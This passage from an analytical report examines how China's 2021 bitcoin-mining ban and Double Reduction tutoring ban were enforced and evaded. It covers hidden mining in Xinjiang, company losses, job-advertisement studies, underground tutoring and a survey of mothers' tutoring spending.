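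The proxies may have distorted the data for longer than two months. The Cambridge researchers know of no meaningful mining in Germany or Ireland, yet the two countries together had about 5 percent of the reported total in January 2022. Reported mining in Russia fell from 13.56 EH/s in August 2021 to 8.74 in January, which puzzled the researchers because Russia has cheap energy and borders China. They suggested that political risk deterred miners. Another possibility is that some of the machines counted in Russia in August were actually in Sichuan.

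### Kazakhstan, the United States and the atmosphere

Kazakhstan took in mining machines faster than its grid could handle. The geographer Hugo Estecahandy spent three months there in 2023 interviewing people in the business. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border from China. Most of the newcomers wanted hosting, in which a local company rents out space and power and the client owns the machines. A sales manager at one large company told Estecahandy he was getting dozens of calls a day from China. The company had just built a 180-megawatt site and still couldn't meet the demand.

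Kazakhstan's share of the world's hash rate rose from 8.2 percent in April 2021 to 18.1 percent in August. The country's electricity use grew 8 percent that year, compared with the usual 1 or 2 percent, and the old power lines between the coal stations in the north and the cities in the south could not carry the extra load. On 25 January 2022 a blackout hit all of southern Kazakhstan and parts of Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan.

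The Kazakh government then ran its own crackdown, and in March 2022 it announced the closure of 106 mines, 55 of which had stopped voluntarily. Estecahandy's interviews show how miners learn to hide. One woman registered her small mines to pay the proper electricity rate, and soon afterwards the power company and the police came to shut them down. A policeman laughed and told her she shouldn't have declared them. Undeclared mines nearby kept running. At another site, in a former textile factory, the operators had allegedly bribed electricity workers to get a preferential rate meant for making clothes.

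The United States eventually gained the most, with its share of global bitcoin mining rising from 16.8 percent in April 2021 to 35.4 percent in August and 37.84 percent the following January. Some of this would have happened anyway, since American mining was already growing faster than mining in the rest of the world before Chinese provinces began closing mines. The state of Georgia had about 31 percent of the American total at the end of 2021.

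Officials in Beijing had justified the ban partly on climate grounds, but it seems to have made bitcoin's electricity dirtier. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* that the renewable share of the network's electricity fell from an average of about 42 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in August 2021, and that emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by about 17 percent. Miners had lost access to Sichuan's hydropower and were now buying electricity generated from Kazakh coal and American gas.

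August 2021 is a poor month for this comparison because the Cambridge map then showed no mining in China. If 14 to 30 EH/s was still running there in the rainy season, all of it on hydropower, the renewable share would have been 34 to 44 percent, and at the top of that range there would have been no fall. Some of the hidden machines surely ran on coal. The network before the shutdown would also have used unusually large amounts of hydropower in August, so a comparison with the previous August would have shown a steeper fall. The electricity probably did get dirtier, but it is uncertain by how much.

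A less dramatic forecast, made before the ban by Sang and others and cited by Ibañez and colleagues, was that a Chinese ban would change global emissions from cryptocurrency mining by between −0.2 and +4.4 percent. The low figure assumes that miners spread out in proportion to where mining already was, and the high one assumes that they went wherever moving was most profitable. Ibañez and colleagues, some of whom work for a foundation that promotes blockchain technology, prefer the method behind the low figure. Under either assumption, the ban removed the emissions from China's total but did little or nothing to reduce them globally.

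### Hidden mining since 2022

The Cambridge map stopped at January 2022. Since then most people have relied on Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, an American company that sells mining machines, software and pool services. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), the estimates combine pool data with trade in mining machines and the use of machine software. Luxor's daily dealings with miners help it make these estimates, but outsiders can't check its calculations, and its figures aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

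| Date of the data | China's share | EH/s in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | about 70 (estimate) | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | perhaps 14 to 30 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | about 145 | Hashrate Index |
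| December 2025 | 11.7% | about 125 | ForkLog |
| March 2026 | 12% | about 120 | Bitcoinist |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | about 115 | Philpot |

The data company CryptoQuant gave a higher estimate of China's share in November 2025, at 15 to 20 percent. Machine sales also suggest a higher share. Canaan, a Chinese maker of mining machines, got 2.8 percent of its revenue from China in 2022 and about 30 percent in 2024. Throughout 2025, people in the supply chain told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that brokers were sending large batches of machines to Xinjiang, though the publication could not verify this.

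Xinjiang is well suited to hidden mining. It covers about a sixth of China, few people live in most of it, and it has far more coal, wind and sunshine than its factories and households can use. Power lines carry only some of the surplus to eastern China. A miner there told Reuters in November 2025 that much of the energy could not be sent out of the region, so people used it for mining.

Such a deal can benefit both the miner and the power station. In October 2026, according to COINTURK's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026), a miner earned about $37 a day for each petahash per second (a thousandth of an exahash). A mid-range machine uses about 20 joules per trillion guesses, so that much computing draws 20 kilowatts, or 480 kilowatt-hours a day. The miner can therefore pay up to about 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour before losing money, or about 5 cents with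 older machines that use 30 joules. A power station whose surplus would otherwise earn nothing gains by selling it for 3 cents, and the county that taxes the station has little reason to object.

It is hard to establish how far local officials tolerate hidden mining, because nobody involved has much reason to talk about it. The Cambridge researchers thought that hidden miners survived by using scattered small sites and off-grid power, so officials could be unaware of them. That explanation looks incomplete at today's scale. The hidden mines need as much electricity as a couple of large power stations produce, and some of the people selling it must know what their customers do. Whether the county government also knows, or has decided not to ask, probably varies from place to place.

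Tolerance of hidden mining also has limits. In 2025 anonymous posts on X claimed that police had raided mines in Xinjiang and seized hundreds of thousands of machines, a claim TheEnergyMag repeated only as a rumour. On 28 November the People's Bank of China met with twelve other bodies, including the police ministry and the NDRC, to discuss crypto speculation. About two weeks later, reports spread that inspectors were closing mines in Xinjiang. Jianping Kong, the founder of a Chinese chip company, wrote that the network had lost about 100 EH/s of computing power in a day, which he estimated was equivalent to at least 400,000 machines.

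There are good reasons to doubt the size of that number. It would have been more than two-thirds of the hashrate that Hashrate Index attributed to China that autumn. Hashrate is estimated from the number of blocks the network produces, which is only around 144 a day, so chance alone moves a one-day estimate by about 8 percent, or more than 80 EH/s at that time. American miners also switch off in cold weather, when power is expensive, and the global total alone can't distinguish this from a closure in Xinjiang.

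But on Hashrate Index's figures, China lost about 20 EH/s between the autumn and the end of December, while the rest of the world was still adding machines. That is consistent with a real crackdown, roughly a fifth as large as the rumour. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, thinks that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing hidden mining. The later figures are weaker support for this. Between December and June China's hash rate fell by about 8 percent, but the whole network's fell by 12 percent because bitcoin's price had halved and old machines were no longer profitable. Chinese miners cut back slightly less than miners elsewhere, which would be odd if inspectors were closing many of them.

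### More computing on less power

Hidden mining in China ran at about 115 EH/s in June 2026, more than one and a half times the hash rate of the legal industry in April 2021. Electricity use is a fairer measure of the ban's effect, because the ban was meant to save energy and mining machines have become much more efficient since 2021.

The whole Bitcoin network used about 89 terawatt-hours in 2021, according to Cambridge's revised estimate, or roughly 10 gigawatts on average. The hash rate averaged about 145 EH/s, so the network used 70 joules per trillion guesses, including cooling. At that efficiency, China's 70 EH/s would have drawn about 4.9 gigawatts just before the ban.

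The best machines now on sale use 9 to 12 joules, according to COINTURK, but hidden miners probably own few of them. People who might lose their equipment to an inspector have reason to buy it cheaply and second-hand. The result depends heavily on what one assumes about the fleet:

| Joules per trillion guesses | Power for 115 EH/s | Compared with April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (nearly all new machines) | 1.4 GW | 28% |
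| 20 (mixed fleet) | 2.3 GW | 47% |
| 30 (mostly old machines) | 3.5 GW | 70% |

The middle row is probably closest. If so, hidden mining uses about half as much electricity as the legal industry did, or around 20 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 0.2 percent of China's electricity.

China has also not regained its earlier share of mining. If it had kept its 46 percent, it would have had more than 430 EH/s by June 2026, nearly four times what it has. That comparison overstates what the ban prevented, because China's share was falling well before 2021, and American miners with access to the stock market would have kept taking business from Chinese ones. But a share of 25 percent would still have been twice today's. Large Chinese companies can't openly build mines at home, borrow for them or list them on an exchange, and hidden miners can't replace that investment.

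## Private tutoring: how for-profit companies were closed

A power company can stop a bitcoin mine by cutting off its electricity, but a tutoring company needs little more than a teacher, a room and parents who will pay. The party and cabinet offices behind the Double Reduction policy therefore restricted several parts of the business at once: licences, shareholders, timetables, prices, cash and advertising. According to Bloomberg's *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023), the government wanted to ease the burden on families and curb the "disorderly expansion of capital" in education. The second aim helps to explain why so many of the rules concern owners and money.

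### What each rule did to a company's income

The policy's full text is the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). Article 13 froze new licences, which stopped the chains from opening branches, as they had done to grow, but did not cut their income from existing ones. Online companies had more to lose. Previously they had only needed to file their details with a provincial government, but now they had to apply for approval. A company that failed would lose the licence it needed to run a commercial website.

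Tutoring companies that became non-profits could still charge fees and pay their staff, but their owners could no longer take the surplus, which removed the reason for owning the business. The change also cut off new investment because, as the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade explains, Chinese rules on non-profits effectively prevent such companies from listing or raising capital from private investors.

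The policy also banned those sources of money separately. Caixin Global's *China Spells Out Sweeping Reforms to Turn After-School Tutors Into Non-Profits* (2021) reports that academic tutoring companies could no longer sell shares to the public, and that listed companies could not invest stock-market money in them or buy their assets. Lawyers at Conventus Law (2021) found the ban on "capital-related activities" vague, but thought that, as written, it stopped tutoring companies from selling equity to any outside investor.

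Article 13 also extended the ban on foreign shareholders to variable interest entities, a common loophole in which foreigners own a company abroad that controls a Chinese business through contracts instead of shares. The big chains depended on this structure. For example, a Cayman Islands company publishes New Oriental's *Annual Report for FY2023*. The bans on capital did not cut companies' fee income. They most hurt online companies, which had been spending investors' money on advertisements and cheap trial lessons.

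The timetable rules cut fee income directly. Companies could no longer teach school subjects at weekends, on public holidays or in the winter and summer vacations. For example, a centre that could previously teach from 6 to 8.30 pm on weekdays and for 12 hours a day at weekends would go from 36.5 hours a week to 12.5. If it could also teach 12 hours a day through 12 weeks of vacation, it would keep about 500 of some 2,470 hours a year, or a fifth. Few centres filled every hour, but weekends and summers were the busy times, so the share of income at risk was probably about as large as the share of hours lost. Online classes had to finish by 9 pm and last no more than 30 minutes.

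Officials also took control of prices through government-guided pricing, in which the local government sets a standard fee and limits how far a company can depart from it. Double Reduction introduced this as a trial in nine cities, including Beijing and Shanghai. In October 2021 the education ministry and five other bodies applied it nationwide to academic tutoring for grades 1 to 9.

Prepaid fees had worked as an interest-free loan from parents. A company that collected a year's fees in September could spend them on branches and advertising before it had taught the lessons, and if it then failed, parents couldn't get a refund. The 2018 standards had already limited prepayment to three months. The October notice set the limit at three months or 60 class hours and made it much easier to enforce. Companies had to put new prepaid fees into a special bank account separate from their own funds,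 or a local government could instead require a deposit of at least three months' fees for every pupil. Deposits also had to cover fees already collected for lessons not yet taught. The notice also banned tuition loans and gave provinces until 15 November to fix any problems.

A centre with 1,000 pupils paying 1,000 yuan a month might once have held a year's fees, or 12 million yuan of parents' money. Now it could collect at most three months' fees in advance, or 3 million yuan, and couldn't spend the money freely. The frequently quoted limit of 5,000 yuan (about $720) comes from a later guideline on non-academic classes, described in *Continued crackdown on after-school courses* (Zou, 2023). The education ministry and the China Consumers Association treated the two limits separately when they ordered checks on fees in 2023. Officials were still tightening control of prepaid fees in March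 2025, when the ministry told institutions to connect to a national platform and bring all such fees under government supervision, according to *China strengthens oversight of off-campus educational bodies* (Zhao, 2025).

The advertising ban worked more slowly. It covered mainstream and new media, public places, online platforms and billboards in residential areas, as well as exercise books, school uniforms and school buses. A tutoring company loses the pupils who finish grade 9 each summer, so without advertising its income shrinks even if every current family is happy.

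Smaller rules barred companies from offering apps that let a child photograph a question and look up the answer, and from hiring foreign teachers living abroad. The hiring ban was a disaster for China Online Education Group, which sold live English lessons with teachers in the Philippines.

Enforcing these rules took far more departments than cutting off electricity to bitcoin miners. Under Article 28, more than a dozen departments had duties, with the education ministry coordinating. Civil affairs offices registered the non-profits, market regulators checked fees and advertisements, and financial regulators monitored the prepaid money. The policy also changed how local officials were judged. Superiors could no longer set them targets for how many pupils went on to the next stage of schooling, and assessments of counties and schools would include how much families' spending on tutoring had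 fallen.

A large company could have stayed in business under any one of these rules, but together they limited it to teaching on weekday evenings, at prices the government set, for no profit. Nobody ordered the industry giants New Oriental and TAL Education Group to close. By late 2021, both had announced that they would stop tutoring at the compulsory level, according to the Australian Department of Education.

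### Exempt and half-exempt classes

The rules were strictest for grades 1 to 9 and for children too young for school.

| Type of class | Rules from July 2021 |
|---|---|
| School subjects, grades 1 to 9 | Non-profit providers only, no new licences, no weekend or holiday classes |
| School subjects, senior high school | Still legal, but no new licences, and officials were to manage providers along similar lines |
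| Preschool, ages 3 to 6 | No online classes, no teaching of school subjects or foreign languages, no new licences |
| Arts, sports, science and technology | Still legal for profit, with a licence from the relevant authority, but no teaching of school subjects |

The policy was vague about tutoring for senior high school students. *Revision class*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concluded only that local governments probably could not approve new centres at that level. The policy required existing centres to be managed along similar lines but left provinces to decide how similar the rules should be. Companies could keep selling classes for the university entrance exam, but they risked officials extending the full ban to these classes.

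Officials wanted arts and sports classes, and schools could bring in outside providers to run them after lessons. But it was hard to decide what counted as a school subject. The policy banned academic lessons for preschoolers under names such as "thinking training". Centres could also disguise lessons for older pupils this way, and an inspector would have to sit through the lesson to notice.

### Share prices, closures and revenue

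Shares in the best-known companies fell by more than 50 percent when the policy came out, according to Sixth Tone, which put the combined loss of New Oriental, TAL and Gaotu Techedu (formerly GSX Techedu) at over 109 billion yuan ($17 billion) as of 23 July. That was the day before the official release, so investors had evidently seen the text. Class Central compiled market values for five companies from earlier in the year, in billions of dollars:

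| Company | 16 February 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 24 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAL Education Group | 52.54 | 2.84 | 2.44 |
| New Oriental | 33.49 | 3.27 | 2.78 |
| GSX Techedu (Gaotu) | 27.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Youdao | 4.25 | 1.06 | 1.76 |
| China Online Education Group | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Total | 118.5 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

New Oriental, TAL and Gaotu lost most of their value before the announcement. Together they were worth $114 billion in February and $6.75 billion on 26 July. If the $17 billion was their loss on the news, they were worth about $24 billion just before it and lost about 72 percent of that. If the news only halved their value, they were worth about $13.5 billion just before it. Either way, they had already lost roughly $90 billion to $100 billion over the previous five months.

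Some of the earlier fall had nothing to do with policy, since GSX's shares collapsed in March when banks sold off the holdings of Archegos, a failed American investment fund. But investors also had warnings of the crackdown. Xi's reform commission had approved the policy in May, and Zawya's *China's education crackdown flunks economics* mentions a Reuters report of 16 June that a tougher crackdown than expected was coming. The five companies' total value hardly changed between July and January, so investors seem to have treated the ban as permanent from the start. Only Youdao recovered, and it also sold electronic dictionaries and other devices.

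The closures took months. By late October 2021, according to the Australian Department of Education, Beijing had 60 percent fewer tutoring institutions and about 35,000 people had left the industry in Shanghai. Nationally, according to China's education ministry, the number of institutions fell by more than 90 percent within a year. Zou reported that by February 2023 the number of offline academic institutions for primary and middle school pupils had fallen from 124,000 to about 5,000 (96 percent), and the number of online ones from 263 to 34 (87 percent).

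These figures count registrations, and they came from officials who knew their superiors would judge them on the results. A maths centre that became an art studio counts as a closure, even if it went on teaching maths. Tutors who worked from home were never counted. The figures are good evidence that the licensed industry disappeared, but not of how much tutoring stopped. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that the policy increased families' use of tutoring.

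Company accounts are harder to adjust. TAL Education Group had revenue of just over $1 billion in the year to February 2023, 76.8 percent less than the year before. Its managers said on the results call, transcribed in StatementDog's *TAL Education Group (TAL) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, that this was the company's first full year without academic classes from kindergarten to grade 9. In the final quarter revenue fell by only 50.3 percent, from $541.2 million to $269.0 million, because the same quarter a year earlier already included two months without those classes.

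*The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*, in Cornell Policy Review, quotes a similar account of 2021 from New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong. He said the company's market value had fallen by 90 percent and its operating income by 80 percent. It had laid off 60,000 people and spent nearly 20 billion yuan on refunds to parents, redundancy pay and cancelled leases. The 80 percent probably describes the worst months, since New Oriental's revenue for the year to May 2022 fell by only about 27 percent. It still had its senior high classes and its courses for students going abroad. Monitoring companies' bank accounts mattered because a company that had already spent its pupils' fees could not have refunded them.

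### Counting the lost job openings

The most careful measurement of the closures comes from *Biting the hand that teaches* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses online job advertisements and official records of firms opening and closing. The ban hit every city at once, so there was no untouched city to use as a comparison. The paper instead uses a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how outcomes changed in cities the ban hit harder with how they changed in cities it hit less hard. It assumes that the ban hit cities with more school-age children harder because their tutoring markets were larger.

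Within four months, job advertisements from tutoring firms fell by 89 percent, the number of new tutoring firms halved and the number closing tripled. Cities lost about 50 more education job advertisements a month for every additional 10,000 children. Hiring and new registrations were still depressed in 2022, according to VoxChina.

Comparing cities removes the effect of anything that hit the whole country equally, such as a general slowdown. It doesn't remove the effect of shocks that were worse in cities with many children, which tend to be large. Covid outbreaks and the property slump, both in the second half of 2021, could have been such shocks. The number of children is also a rough measure of the size of the tutoring market, because a poor city can have many children and few tutoring centres. But neither problem could plausibly produce an 89 percent fall in one industry's hiring in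 four months.

The national total is less certain. Huang and colleagues estimate that China lost over 3 million job openings in four months, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Their city figures give roughly the same result. They describe 10,000 children as 2 percent of the total in an average city, which implies about 500,000 children per city and 150 million across 300 such cities. A loss of 50 job advertisements a month per 10,000 children is then 750,000 a month, or 3 million in four months.

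That calculation seems to give too high a figure. The economists put the 50 lost advertisements at 2.2 percent of the education total. If 2 percent of a city's children account for 2.2 percent of its education advertisements, then all of its children account for 110 percent, which is impossible. Rounding could explain the excess, and the economists may have scaled up in some other way, but 3 million still looks more like an upper limit than a middle estimate.

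The 3 million figure is also a number of openings, although the journal article's abstract calls it "job losses". A centre with 100 teachers might have to replace five who leave every month. If it closes overnight, 100 people lose their jobs, but only 20 advertisements go missing over the next four months. If it stays open but stops replacing teachers who leave, the same 20 advertisements go missing and nobody is dismissed. A company with high turnover might also advertise one post several times a year, so 3 million missing advertisements could represent far fewer than 3 million posts.

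Job sites also give a skewed picture of employment in China. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, compared postings from 2022 to 2026 with the 2020 census. Education had 4.1 percent of the jobs but 2.4 percent of the postings, though the ban may explain part of that gap. The top two tiers of cities had 20 percent of the jobs but 54.8 percent of the postings. A tutoring centre in a county town that hired through friends would be missing from job-site data both before and after the ban.

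Job advertisements are therefore good evidence of when companies stopped hiring and how abruptly. Layoff figures are better evidence of lost jobs, but they cover single companies or cities, such as New Oriental's 60,000 layoffs. *Double Reduction Policy in Chinese Education* (Shcheglova, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the industry employed over 10 million people.

Huang and colleagues also estimate that at least 11 billion yuan of value-added tax was lost over 18 months. Tutoring companies could generally pay this tax at 3 percent of sales, which would imply about 370 billion yuan of lost sales, or about 245 billion a year. That is well above Shcheglova and colleagues' estimate of 87 billion yuan for the entire market and well below Oliver Wyman's 800 billion, so it may help to narrow the range.

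Arts and sports classes contracted too, even though the government was trying to encourage them, and including them roughly doubled the estimated damage. Part of the reason was that many entrepreneurs owned both academic and non-academic businesses, so a dance studio could fail along with the maths centre that helped to pay its rent. The October rules on prepaid fees probably hurt as well, because they applied to non-academic classes. In Zhou's theory, campaigns overshoot because officials are afraid to do too little. Here much of the overshoot came through the owners' finances, so it is harder for a government to prevent by telling officials to be careful.

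### What the companies sold instead

New Oriental's best-known new business was selling food and books on livestreams. Its online arm, now called East Buy, started doing this in December 2021, with former teachers as presenters. One of them, Dong Yuhui, became famous in June 2022 for teaching English vocabulary while he sold steak and rice. Viewers bought about 10 billion yuan of goods in the year to May 2023, but the company keeps only part of that, so the figure isn't comparable with tutoring fees. New Oriental also expanded courses that were still legal, such as English for college students.

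TAL stayed closer to its old business. Its managers named enrichment learning (its term for non-academic classes), smart books and smart devices as the parts that grew in the year to February 2023. A learning tablet can cover much of the same material as a maths class, but TAL sells it as a product, and the rules on licences and weekends apply to institutions that teach. TAL could therefore keep earning money from its knowledge of teaching school subjects after closing its classrooms.

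Sales soon grew again, from a low base. TAL Education Group (2024) reported revenue of $373.5 million for September to November 2023, 60 percent more than a year earlier. Its operating loss was almost unchanged, at $32.2 million compared with $32.9 million, so the new products were bringing in sales but not yet profits. A later easing of the rules helped its revenue reach about $3 billion in the year to February 2026, roughly two-thirds of its revenue in the last year before the closures took full effect.

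New Oriental and TAL could afford to experiment because they had cash, famous names and, in New Oriental's case, other courses to sell. Most of the 119,000 institutions that left the ministry's list were much smaller. They had no money to design a tablet or build a shopping channel, and their teachers' skill was in teaching school subjects.

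## Private tutoring: where families and teachers went after the ban

The big tutoring companies stopped teaching school subjects to younger pupils within months, but those pupils still had to compete for places in senior high schools, and the dismissed teachers still had the skills to tutor them. Some teachers carried on in secret and charged more. Researchers disagree about how many children they reached. National surveys mostly suggest that fewer children had academic tutoring after the ban and that richer families kept more of it, but a large online survey of mothers suggests that tutoring grew.

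### Lessons out of sight

The simplest way round the ban was a private lesson at home. Liu Guodong, a tutor in the southern city of Foshan, told Varsity that he had to sneak into pupils' homes at weekends. His teaching had dropped from 40 hours a week to three, and his income had dropped by 80 percent. If he had no other work, he was earning about 2.7 times as much per hour as before, since he made 20 percent of his old income in 7.5 percent of the hours.

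According to Radio Free Asia's *China's Cram School Ban Creates Black Market in Private Tutoring*, some tutors arrived disguised as domestic helpers or appliance repair workers. Richer families could employ a live-in tutor. In September 2021 the education ministry told local officials to look out for live-in tutors, "high-end housekeeping" and private classes that several families paid for together. Other tutors taught online, and the rules on online companies did little to stop one-to-one lessons over ordinary video calls.

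Small tutoring groups met in flats after the ban. The Star's *China’s underground tuition industry raises concerns of high costs, quality among parents* (2024) reports that organisers told a Beijing woman named Cheng the location of her daughter's classes only on the day. Some were in a classmate's home, and the family once travelled to the suburbs for a two-hour maths class on a school night.

Other centres stayed open and changed the names of their courses. In Shanghai, one centre offered maths as "logical thinking" and English as "drama and hosting". A mother there gave the tutors "extra pocket money" to make sure her son got a place.

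Many of the new tutors were university students. A Beijing mother, Zoe Pan, told the newspaper that officials could hardly ever detect their one-to-one lessons, which are a legal grey area. State school teachers became more reluctant to tutor in their spare time because they could lose a secure job if caught.

Nguyen and Feng report in *After School Tutoring Persists Despite "Double-Reduction" Policy* that lessons also moved into state schools. Three university students told them that 70 to 80 percent of their friends had stayed at school for extra hours, usually for free supervised study. This is weak evidence about the ban, because the three were describing senior high school and Double Reduction mainly covered grades 1 to 9.

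Parents also spent money on legal substitutes, such as the study trips and non-academic courses mentioned in The Star's *China education* (2023). Families bought 6.3 million learning tablets in 2025 for 19.9 billion yuan, or about 3,150 yuan each, according to Caixin's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026). Some families seem to have paid more for housing instead. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026), a study of Seoul, cites a 2025 finding that Double Reduction raised property values in districts with good schools.

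### What the lessons cost

Pan paid 300 yuan an hour for her son's classes before the ban and 450 yuan afterwards. The hourly price Cheng paid for a class of about ten rose from about 350 to 500 yuan. At the new price, two hours a week for 40 weeks would cost Cheng 40,000 yuan, about half the average Beijing resident's disposable income in 2023. A tutor with ten pupils at that price would take in 5,000 yuan an hour.

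A former cram school employee told Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, that one-to-one lessons cost at least 3,000 yuan an hour in late 2021. That is ten times what Pan used to pay for a class. A few families may have paid that much during the first panic, but the figure is a poor guide to the usual price.

Legal tutoring became cheaper at the same time, though most families had no place available nearby. The education ministry reported in 2022 that the average fee at the surviving institutions had fallen by 40 percent.

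Parents also needed connections to find a tutor. A mother who worked in Guangzhou while her children lived in a distant county told the South China Morning Post that she had no way of finding a tutor and couldn't have afforded one. Parents who did find one took a risk on quality, because tutors often refused to give personal information and no well-known company vouched for them any longer.

### Hotlines, raids and fines

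Officials relied heavily on informers. By the end of August 2021, five weeks after the policy came out, the ministry had received more than 8,000 reports about extra lessons. Some reports came from pupils. In October 2023 a pupil in Shanxi province rang the local education authority more than ten times in an hour because his school was holding classes during a national holiday. Three months later a junior high pupil in Hubei reported his own illegal tutoring to the police, complaining that he had too much work.

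Shenzhen's education bureau said its inspectors had visited more than 5,000 centres and closed hundreds. National rules on penalties took effect in October 2023, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious cases. In August 2024 Guangzhou authorities published examples of illegal classes, their third warning that year. They had fined the organisers between 12,038 and 110,820 yuan (about $1,700 to $15,600) and made them refund parents.

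For a class like Cheng's, the largest of those fines equals about 22 hours of fees. Refunds could be a heavier penalty, since an organiser might have to return a whole term's income. But the risk of being caught seems to have fallen. Cheng said that her daughter had attended weekly classes at a fixed address since 2023 and that parents heard less about raids. They took this as permission to continue as long as the organisers weren't too obvious.

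Zhou's theory of campaigns would predict this, because officials eventually turn to other priorities. Liu and colleagues make the same point about Double Reduction. They think slackening enforcement probably led the ministry to hold a national meeting in January 2024 to demand more vigour.

### A survey of 10,120 mothers

Liu and colleagues, the economists who found that tutoring increased, have produced the most detailed study of how families responded. In October 2023 they began surveying mothers through Wenjuanxing, a Chinese survey website. They kept 10,120 responses and discarded 4,201 that were incomplete, inconsistent or suspiciously quick. Each mother recalled one child's tutoring, its cost, the child's class ranking and the time parents spent on schoolwork for each year from 2019 to 2023.

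To measure how strictly each city enforced the policy, the economists counted official documents and online news articles that linked Double Reduction with undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or public disclosure of offenders. They made separate counts for the last five months of 2021, for 2022 and for 2023. The highest count was about 1,200 and the median was 137. They sorted the cities into six groups by count and used the lowest group, with 200 reports or fewer, for comparison.

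They used difference-in-differences, as in the research on job advertisements, but compared cities by their number of reports and measured each child's tutoring against that child's usual level. They adjusted for factors including household income, local Covid cases and the share of pupils who could go on to academic senior high schools.

| Reports in the city | Any tutoring (points) | Academic tutoring (points) | Individual lessons, among tutored children (points) | Spending (log) | Parents' help with schoolwork (minutes a week) |
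|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–400 | +1.9 | +2.8* | +1.4 | +0.18 | +15 |
| 400–600 | +2.7 | +4.0* | +3.6* | +0.25 | +7 |
| 600–800 | +6.6* | +7.9* | +5.6* | +0.62* | +20 |
| 800–1,000 | +4.5* | +5.9* | +3.1 | +0.40* | +20 |
| 1,000–1,200 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.1* | +0.31 | +18 |

*Figures from Liu and colleagues, relative to cities with 200 reports or fewer. An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the 5 percent level. "Points" are percentage points.*

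More children had tutoring in cities with more reports, and individual lessons account for most of the difference. The share of tutored children who attended an institution hardly changed. Academic tutoring rose about twice as much as arts and sports classes. Parents spent only 7 to 20 more minutes a week helping their children, on top of nine or ten hours.

Enrolment rose less in the cities with the most reports than in those with 600 to 800. Liu and colleagues suggest that very strict enforcement left families short of tutors. That is plausible, but the estimates are imprecise and the difference could be due to chance.

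The results for poorer families are more worrying. The economists divided households into quarters by income and treated the index as a continuous scale, whose unit seems to be a thousand reports. Enrolment rose 5.3 to 6.4 points in the upper three quarters. In the poorest quarter it fell 1.3 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. Children in that quarter also fell 1.2 points in class rankings, even though their parents spent an extra 33 minutes a week helping them. Mothers with low-earning husbands became more likely to work or look for work, perhaps to pay for tutoring later.

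Mothers reported the rankings, which averaged 73 in 2023. If the scale is a percentile, the average should be near 50, so either the sample had unusually good pupils or the mothers overstated their children's rankings. The drop of 1.2 points is small on such a scale, but overstatement alone wouldn't produce it, because the economists compared each child with the same mother's reports for other years.

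### Extra spending or extra pupils

Liu and colleagues say that families in cities with heavier enforcement spent between 18 and 62 percent more on tutoring. These percentages are the logarithmic changes in the table multiplied by 100, which is accurate only for small changes. A rise of 0.62 in the logarithm is a rise of 86 percent in spending (e^0.62 ≈ 1.86).

Neither figure describes household budgets well. About half of the observations are children with no tutoring, whose parents presumably spent nothing on it, and zero has no logarithm. Economists often get around this by adding one yuan to everyone's spending before taking the logarithm, and Liu and colleagues probably did the same. The average tutored child in their sample cost about 12,000 yuan a year, so starting tutoring at that price raises a child's logarithm from 0 to about 9.4. If 6.6 extra children in every hundred start, the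 average rises by 0.62, which matches the estimate in the table. The other rows agree almost as well.

So the spending result probably reflects higher enrolment. It is little evidence that families already paying for tutoring had to pay more, although Pan and Cheng certainly did. At the sample's enrolment rates for 2022 and 2023, 6.6 extra children enrolled in every hundred would raise average spending per child, measured in yuan, by 10 to 12 percent.

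### Enforcement or publicity

A count of documents and news articles can be high for reasons other than strict enforcement. Where underground tutoring is spreading, inspectors have more violations to find and journalists have more to write about, so the tutoring could cause the reports. Large cities also have more news outlets, and the index is a raw count, not adjusted for population. Tracking the same children over time controls for lasting differences between cities, but tutoring might still have recovered faster in large, rich cities after the pandemic. When the economists controlled for local income per person and pupil–teacher ratios, the effect on enrolment fell from 5.1 to 3.9 points and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

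Liu and colleagues defend using news articles because, they argue, enforcement works only if people hear about it. The argument is reasonable, and it fits their explanation that alarmed parents went looking for private tutors. But it also means that the index partly measures how much alarming news parents read. Officials could in principle inspect just as hard with less publicity and alarm fewer parents.

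The economists ran a second version of the test using only official documents. They found documents for 306 cities, 192 of which had mentioned at least one of the five measures. In those 192 cities, enrolment was only 0.7 points higher, spending showed no clear change, and the test no longer showed extra homework help. Individual lessons still rose by 3.1 points among tutored children, and poor families still fell behind rich ones, so these two findings are more robust than the main claim that tutoring increased. Liu and colleagues note that the official measure is crude because it doesn't vary over time within a city.

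The comparison also can't show how tutoring changed nationwide. Suppose the ban cut the share of children with tutors from 40 percent to 25 percent in cities with few reports and to 30 percent in cities with many. The method would show an increase of 5 points, although tutoring had fallen in both groups.

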